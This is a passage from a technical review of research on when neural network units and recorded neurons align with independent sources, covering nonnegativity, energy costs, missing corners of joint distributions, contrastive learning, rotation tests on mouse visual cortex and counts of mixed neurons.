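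The comparison with β-VAEs doesn't isolate the effect of nonnegativity, because the constrained networks also had a weight penalty. Adding only a ReLU to a β-VAE is a better control, and it raised the MIG on Shapes3D. But a VAE already tends to align variables with individual units, because its loss favours hidden values that vary independently. The result therefore shows that nonnegativity strengthens this tendency, but not that it can produce alignment on its own.

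### Corners, centres and correlations

The range condition predicts that dependence between sources matters mainly when it removes extreme combinations. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues tested this in nonlinear networks by making the sources dependent in three ways. They cut a corner from the joint distribution, removed data from its middle, or added correlations while keeping every corner. They compared networks whose sources were equally dependent, as measured by normalised multi-information. If dependence itself caused mixing, all three changes would have similar effects in these matched networks.

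Correlated sources complicate the scoring, because a unit that encodes one source also carries information about the sources correlated with it. The researchers therefore measured each unit's information about a source with all the other sources held fixed. Apart from that, their score works like MIR.

They used three tasks:

| Task | Sources | Layer scored |
|---|---|---|
| Report "what" and "where" from an image | 2, with nine values each | 25 ReLU units |
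| Reproduce the sources through a nonlinear autoencoder | 3, with 21 values each | 6 units with a penalty on negative activity |
| Reproduce Isaac3D images | 6 | 12 units with ten possible values each |

In the first task, each image had 81 pixels in nine regions, with a single pixel lit. The network output the lit pixel's region and its position within that region, each as a number from 1 to 9. Because each pixel had its own input weights, the hidden layer could respond to the 81 combinations in almost any pattern. Yet when the two numbers were independent, each hidden unit responded to only one of them, provided that the network had a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights. Without these constraints, each unit responded to both numbers. The researchers got the same results when they replaced the lit pixel with letter-like shapes.

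Cutting a corner caused much more mixing than the other two changes at the same level of dependence. One of these removed data along the diagonals, from the centre outwards, and did not make the units mix even when the cut reached a single point in each corner. The other duplicated data along a diagonal, which correlated the two numbers but kept all 81 combinations.

Removing one combination from a corner left the units aligned, while larger cuts produced mixed units. For an affine code that receives the two numbers directly, the exact range condition implies that units stay aligned if a triangle of six combinations is missing from a corner, but not if ten are missing. Units in both the network and the affine code therefore stay aligned when a small corner is missing, but the two thresholds need not agree because the network's input weights are penalized differently.

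The three-source autoencoder gave the same ordering. Its encoder and decoder were both nonlinear, so it is further from the linear theory than a network with a linear readout from its hidden layer.

The image network was a quantised autoencoder with ten possible values for each hidden unit, a strong penalty on its weights and no nonnegativity constraint. The researchers trained it on 12,288 images from Isaac3D, a set of realistic rendered scenes, and again found that removing corners from the data caused the most mixing. They see quantisation as a counterpart to the biological constraints because it makes the units' axes special and limits how much of the space the code can use. The experiment extends the pattern to another kind of network, but it isn't evidence that nonnegativity matters. It suggests that missing corners may matter whenever a constraint favours the units' axes and the code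 has to be compact.

### Networks with recurrent connections

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, whose units receive their own earlier activity as input. One network had 16 ReLU units and received pulses at two frequencies. It had to produce two cosine waves, one at the sum of the frequencies and one at their difference, which requires nonlinear computation.

When one output frequency was twice the other, the units mixed the two waves. When the ratio was irrational, or was a fraction such as 3/2, they kept the waves separate. The linear theory also predicts mixing for whole-number ratios and separation for irrational ones. Simple fractions such as 3/2 leave gaps in the waves' joint distribution, but the gaps at the corners are too small to make mixing worthwhile.

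In a second experiment, a student network with 64 ReLU units learned to reproduce sequences generated by a small recurrent teacher network with two hidden units. The teacher's two hidden activities served as the sources, and the researchers chose its inputs to give these activities the joint distribution they wanted. The student's units stayed aligned when the sources were correlated but all the corners of the distribution remained, and became mixed when the corners were cut. When the researchers made the corners rarer without removing them, alignment declined more slowly.

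This slower decline agrees with the earlier calculations for codes that may make small errors, not with the exact theorem.

### Nonnegative contrastive learning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, tested nonnegativity in larger image networks because they wanted features that people could interpret. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops, and different features to unrelated images.

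The usual contrastive losses depend only on the dot products or distances between the features of different images, so rotating the features leaves the loss unchanged, as with a linear code. Wang and colleagues added a ReLU to the network's output and proved that, for one version of the loss, training then amounts to nonnegative matrix factorisation. The nonnegative features are fitted so that their dot products match how often two altered images come from the same original, after a normalisation. This is close to the similarity matching that Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii used to separate sources.

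The method needs no activity penalty to discourage biases, because a bias would change the dot products that the network is trying to match.

The theory behind the method concerns classes of images rather than independent sources. Wang and colleagues proved that the best features are unique up to order and scale if each hidden class has at least one image that belongs to no other class. Each of these features gives the probability that an image belongs to one class, multiplied by a constant. This result is therefore closest to the earlier theorem on categories, in which each unit responds to at most one category.

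On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the requirement held only approximately. About 70 per cent of the images activated fewer than 20 features, but none activated just one, and only 16 activated two. The learned features came closer to the ideal when the researchers paired images from the same labelled class. Most of the activity was then in ten features, matching the number of classes in the data.

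The main comparison used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The researchers trained networks with and without the nonnegativity constraint for 200 epochs and repeated each experiment three times. They scored separation by how much information each feature carries about the image that the other features do not. The table lists the average for the top-ranked features, multiplied by 100:

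| Features included | Ordinary contrastive learning | Nonnegative version |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Top 10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| Top 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The advantage is large for the leading features but disappears when averaged over all features. Wang and colleagues attribute its disappearance to the many noisy features in the full set. Nonnegativity did not make the features less useful for recognising images. A linear classifier was right 69.4 per cent of the time when trained on nonnegative features, compared with 68.7 per cent for ordinary features.

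The two kinds of network otherwise had the same design, so the comparison isolates the effect of the ReLU. But the score only measures whether features carry separate information, not whether each one matches a true source, since nobody knows the true sources of photographs. On dSprites, where the sources are known, the constraint raised MIG from 0.037 to 0.065, but both scores are very low, since the maximum is 1. The researchers suggest that the standard image alterations may not suit this dataset. This is plausible because cropping can change a shape's position and size, which are two of the dataset's factors.

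A ReLU also makes features sparse, so Wang and colleagues compared it with a penalty on absolute activity. On CIFAR-10, about 70 per cent of the nonnegative features were zero for a typical image, but only 0.03 per cent were zero with the penalty. This comparison doesn't settle whether sparsity or nonnegativity separates the features, because the penalty produced almost no zeros and the comparison covered only sparsity and accuracy, not separation.

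Studies of other tasks have found similar effects. Whittington and colleagues cite recurrent networks that learned many tasks at once and divided their units into task-specific groups when the activation function was nonnegative. Whittington and Dorrell cite further work in which ReLUs made artificial networks' responses more modular and more like the brain's. These findings concern whole tasks or spatial responses, so they are weaker evidence that independent sources are represented by separate units.

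### Why ReLU networks align when mixed codes cost no more

These experiments conflict with the theory, because ReLU networks often learn aligned units. ON/OFF pairs use the same activity energy at every rotation, and only a few rotations align them with the sources. If training ended at one of these codes at random, almost all the units would be mixed. Something other than the activity energy of these codes must therefore favour alignment.

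A poor local minimum is one possible explanation, but it cannot apply to every network. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington showed that optimising a regularised ReLU network with one hidden layer is a convex problem over the dot products between responses when there are more hidden units than data points. Every local minimum is then a global one. However, convexity does not favour alignment. If an aligned code and a mixed code are both optimal, so is a suitably scaled population that contains the units of both. The convexity result also does not cover the experiments, which used far fewer units than data points, with 188 units for 200,000 samples in one case and 25 units for 81 images in another.

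**Weight penalties.** As in the running example, a strong enough weight penalty gives ON/OFF pairs a higher total penalty than an aligned affine code. For sources spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a single ReLU layer with orthogonal inputs and perpendicular output columns, this happens when λ is above 1/18 (about 0.056). The supervised networks of Whittington and colleagues had λ = 0.1, at which the total penalty is 14 per cent higher for ON/OFF pairs.

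But the target outputs in those experiments were random mixtures, whose columns overlap. Rotated ON/OFF pairs can adapt to the overlaps, unlike aligned units. A rough estimate for six random columns suggests that the two codes use about the same energy, so this explanation may not be enough even for one layer. In a deep network, the comparison also depends on the activity and weights of earlier layers.

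The experiments test this explanation only indirectly. Removing the weight penalty destroyed alignment in the linear network, but that penalty covered both the incoming and readout weights, and a linear network cannot form ON/OFF pairs. The higher MIG of VAEs with stronger weight penalties fits the explanation, though those penalties applied only to the decoder. A direct test would lower λ in a ReLU network and change nothing else. If weight penalties are responsible, alignment should disappear at low λ.

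**The number of units.** The autoencoders and VAEs had only ten hidden units, but six sources need twelve to form six ON/OFF pairs. This shortage limits mixing, though the networks could still have split and rotated some of the sources. It cannot explain the results from the supervised networks, which had at least 180 units in every layer. Varying the number of hidden units while holding the data and penalties constant would test whether the shortage affects mixing.

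Sources that are often zero can favour aligned units even in a nonlinear code. But the six-source networks were trained on uniformly distributed sources, for which every rotation of the ON/OFF code uses the same energy when the target columns are perpendicular. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues thoroughly tested the effect of the sources' joint range, but not that of each source's own distribution.

Training may reach aligned codes more easily than mixed codes that use the same energy. Whittington and colleagues suggest that training may favour using fewer units per source because fewer weights then have to line up. By this reasoning, an ON/OFF pair is harder to learn because its two units have to develop opposite weights. However, learning speed can also favour mixing, as it did in *Make Haste Slowly*.

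To test whether learning dynamics caused the alignment in the earlier experiments, researchers could start a ReLU network at a rotated ON/OFF code instead of at random weights. If the units stayed mixed at a loss no higher than that of the aligned networks, learning dynamics would explain the alignment. If the units moved steadily towards the sources as the loss fell, some penalty that the ON/OFF calculation leaves out would be the better explanation.

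## Tests on recorded neurons

Researchers can record a population of neurons, rotate its activity on a computer and calculate how much energy the rotated code would use. If energy costs determine the axes of neural codes, most rotations should increase energy use. Researchers need this indirect test because they cannot let an animal's firing rates go negative or remove its energy costs, as they can in an artificial network.

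### Rotating activity from the visual cortex

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, ran this test on public recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice. In one dataset, about 20,000 neurons responded to striped gratings at different angles. The researchers sorted the angles into 100 bins and averaged about 45 responses in each. In another dataset, the mice saw photographs. Both datasets come from calcium imaging, which tracks spikes indirectly through fluorescence, so the spike counts are estimates.

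The researchers took subsets of various sizes from the recorded neurons and measured each neuron's activity relative to its spontaneous rate. They multiplied this activity by a random orthogonal matrix, then added to each rotated unit the smallest constant that kept its activity nonnegative. Because rotation preserves dot products, a linear readout can learn any task equally well from either code, so the researchers compared the two codes by total spike count. This is nearly the same comparison as in the energy theory, which uses squared activity instead of summed activity.

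The real code used far fewer spikes than its random rotations, for both gratings and photographs. The paper shows the size of the gap only in plots, and its methods section does not give the number of rotations. The result also held in recordings from the Allen Institute made with electrodes, which detect spikes directly. The real code still used fewer spikes when the researchers accepted only rotations whose peak activity stayed close to that of the real neurons, so the result did not depend on rotated units having unrealistically high peaks.

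But Bordelon and Pehlevan found a code with the same dot products and fewer spikes than the real one by starting from the recorded axes and searching for better rotations with gradient descent. This doesn't necessarily count against the theory, because the search only had to lower the spike count for the stimuli in the experiment, while a mouse's visual cortex has to encode everything the mouse sees. Still, the recordings show only that the real code uses far fewer spikes than a random rotation, while the theory predicts that it uses the fewest possible.

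### Low energy without aligned units

A low spike count doesn't show that each neuron carries a single source. After the offset, a unit's average activity equals the distance between its mean and its lowest response, which is small for any neuron that is silent most of the time, whatever makes it fire. Suppose each neuron has an activity of 1 for five randomly chosen stimuli out of 100 and 0 for the rest, so its average activity is 0.05. A random rotation turns each unit into a sum of many such neurons, so its activity is roughly Gaussian and its lowest response is about 0.55 below its mean. The rotated code uses about eleven times as many spikes, even though the original neurons responded to arbitrary sets of stimuli.

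In the rotation test, a mixed code can even use less energy than an aligned one. For example, a code for two binary sources can give each of their four combinations its own unit, as the lowest-energy code for the exclusive-or task does. Exactly one unit is active at a time, so the summed activity is always 1. After one rotation and the offsets, the code has a unit for s₁, a unit for s₂, a unit for whether the two match, and a silent unit. Each of the first three units is active half the time, so the summed activity averages 1.5. The original code therefore uses less energy, although all its units mix the two sources.

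The grating experiment could not have tested alignment anyway, because only the angle varied, and with a single source every unit is aligned by definition. The photographs vary in many ways, but nobody knows their true sources.

In the peer review that the journal eLife published with Bordelon and Pehlevan's paper, Jeff Beck called the efficiency result "not compelling" because the analysis treats neurons as noiseless. If spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, their variance equals their mean, so a higher baseline makes a neuron noisier. Such a neuron's information about a small change in the stimulus is the squared slope of its response curve divided by its mean spike count. Raising the mean from 1 spike to 2 without changing the slope therefore halves the information.

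Bordelon and Pehlevan agreed that rotation and offsets do not preserve information under Poisson noise, and added this caution to the paper. They also showed that both operations preserve it under Gaussian noise, if the noise rotates with the code. The rotated codes still use more energy, but they may also carry less information, so the visual cortex could have its present axes because they limit noise, because they save energy, or both.

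Testing the full theory would require an experiment in which at least two sources vary in every combination. Researchers could then rotate the recorded activity so that units blend the two sources to different degrees. If each real unit were aligned with a single source and blending raised the spike count, energy would be a plausible explanation for the units' tuning. If the real units mixed the sources even though an aligned rotation used less energy, something else would have to explain their tuning.

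### Shared axes in brains and networks

Another way to test whether axes are arbitrary is to compare two systems that represent the same things. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), Khosla and Williams compared image-recognition networks trained from different starting weights, using a measure that matches the units of one network to those of another. They then gradually rotated one network's activity towards a random set of axes. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not affect how well the units matched.

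The original axes matched better than chance, and the match worsened as the rotation increased. This was also true of networks with different architectures and of networks trained on different image sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Standard networks of this kind use ReLUs and often weight decay, but usually have no penalty on activity, so shared axes probably don't require one.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to several kinds of brain data. They found consistent axes across individuals, across artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. Shared genes could explain why individuals of one species have similar axes, but not why artificial networks have them too. They also report that these axes reduce the number of active neurons and the amount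 of downstream wiring, and improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints. The finding about active neurons agrees with the rotation test in mice. These results come from a conference abstract that gives no numbers, so the size of these advantages is hard to judge.

Shared axes may also arise for reasons other than saving energy. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes them to the demands of hard tasks, which leave few workable solutions. It cites units in the early layers of trained networks that respond to edges at particular orientations, much as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* considers the idea that particular axes improve performance in networks with nonlinear activation functions, which break rotational symmetry. It also notes that networks contain units selective for particular classes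 of image, even though those classes have no biological importance to the networks.

None of these comparisons measures whether the shared units are aligned with sources. Two networks could share mixed units, and the energy theory would predict this if mixing were optimal for their data.

### Counts of mixed neurons

Studies that record neurons while several variables change can test alignment more directly. *Differential clustering of visual and choice- and saccade-related activity* classified neurons in two areas of the macaque brain, V3A and CIP, by whether they responded selectively to visual features, were active around eye movements (saccades), or both. The last column below is the share of neurons that would do both if the two properties were unrelated:

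| Area | Neurons | Neither | Visual only | Saccade only | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3A | 493 | 12% | 31% | 8% | 49% | 46% |
| CIP | 292 | 8% | 29% | 9% | 54% | 52% |

Slightly more neurons show both kinds of selectivity than this calculation predicts, whereas specialization would produce fewer. The excess could arise because some neurons give clearer signals, which makes both kinds easier to detect.

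*Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* classified 27.6 per cent of cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex as purely related to working memory, 28.6 per cent as purely related to preparing a movement, and 43.9 per cent as mixed. "Mixed" here refers to cells whose response to the target's location changed between two delays in the task, which is a narrower meaning than in the macaque study above.

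Experience may also change the proportions. *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex* grouped olfactory cortex cells by the variables that influenced them. In animals' first sessions, 47.8 per cent of the fitted cells were in groups dominated by a single variable. In trained animals, 30.6 per cent were in groups that combined odour with variables such as visual context, reward and licking. The recordings came from different animals, so they do not show whether individual neurons changed. The range condition could explain such a shift if training removed some combinations of odour, context and reward, but a readout that depends on the combinations could also explain it.

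These percentages depend heavily on the statistical threshold. A neuron that responds strongly to one variable and very weakly to another counts as mixed if the experiment has enough trials to detect the weak response, and as specialized if it does not. The energy theory also predicts small departures from alignment for codes that may make errors.

*Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* avoids part of this problem by measuring how strongly each neuron responds to each variable. These strengths fitted a Gaussian distribution, as they would if the population's axes were randomly rotated relative to the task variables. If neurons specialized, most strengths would be near zero and a few would be large. Neurons also encoded two or more variables about as often as they would if each variable's strengths were assigned independently.

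This is evidence against aligned units in the orbitofrontal cortex, at least for the variables in that task. It is weaker evidence against energy saving, because mixing can take less energy when some combinations of variables don't occur, and populations of ON/OFF pairs can use the same energy at every rotation. To test the energy theory, researchers would also need to know the joint range of the variables in the animal's experience and what other brain areas read out from the population.

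### Grid cells and rewards

Two experiments on the entorhinal cortex placed rewards differently and got different results, consistent with the range condition. Butler and colleagues (2019) alternated periods when rewards could appear anywhere with periods when they appeared at particular places. The grid cells' firing patterns rotated, but the cells still encoded only location. Boccara and colleagues (2019) kept the possible reward sites fixed for a whole day, and the grid patterns warped towards them, so the cells carried information about both location and reward. Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to reward placement, but their theorem requires independent variables, and reward depended on location in both experiments. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues pointed out that every combination of location and reward position was possible in Butler's experiment but not in Boccara's.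 They also trained linear recurrent networks to track an animal's location and its displacement from a reward. The networks kept the two variables in separate units as long as some of the simulated rooms had randomly placed rewards, and mixed them only when all the rooms used two fixed sites. The simulations show that the theory can produce both results, but the researchers knew those results when they proposed the explanation, and the experiments differed in more than reward placement. A stronger test would be to predict the outcome in advance and vary only the share of sessions with random rewards. The change might be more gradual in animals than in these networks, since a code that is allowed some errors need not represent rare combinations.

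### Variables that nobody measured

A perfectly aligned neuron can appear mixed if the experimenter doesn't measure the variable it encodes. Suppose three sources, s₁, s₂ and s₃, are each −1 or 1. Half the time all three have the same value, and the rest of the time they vary independently. Every combination occurs, so the optimal code is aligned, but each pair of sources has a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that a neuron encodes only s₃, and an experimenter measures only s₁ and s₂. A regression gives the neuron a weight of 1/3 on each measured source and explains a third of its variance, so the neuron looks evenly mixed. If the experimenter adds s₃ to the regression, the weights on s₁ and s₂ drop to zero.

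Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a linear recurrent network that tracked its displacement from three objects. In half the rooms the objects' positions were random, and in the other half they were clustered along a line, which made the positions correlated without ruling out any combination. Each unit encoded one object. But when the researchers left one object out of their analysis, the units that encoded it appeared to be mixed.

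They suggest that this may account for some of the mixed neurons that Hardcastle and colleagues (2017) found in the entorhinal cortex, which appeared to respond to combinations of position, heading and speed. They don't think it accounts for all of them. Some entorhinal neurons respond to both position and velocity, and there is good evidence that these really are mixed, because the grid system uses them to update its estimate of the animal's position.

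Unmeasured variables can also make mixed neurons look aligned. If a neuron carries s₁ + s₃, and s₃ is unmeasured and independent of the other sources, a regression on s₁ and s₂ assigns weight only to s₁. Counts of specialized neurons are therefore no more reliable than counts of mixed ones. Measuring more variables helps with both errors. Varying the known variables independently of everything else prevents an aligned neuron from looking mixed, but it cannot reveal a second variable that the experiment holds constant or leaves out.
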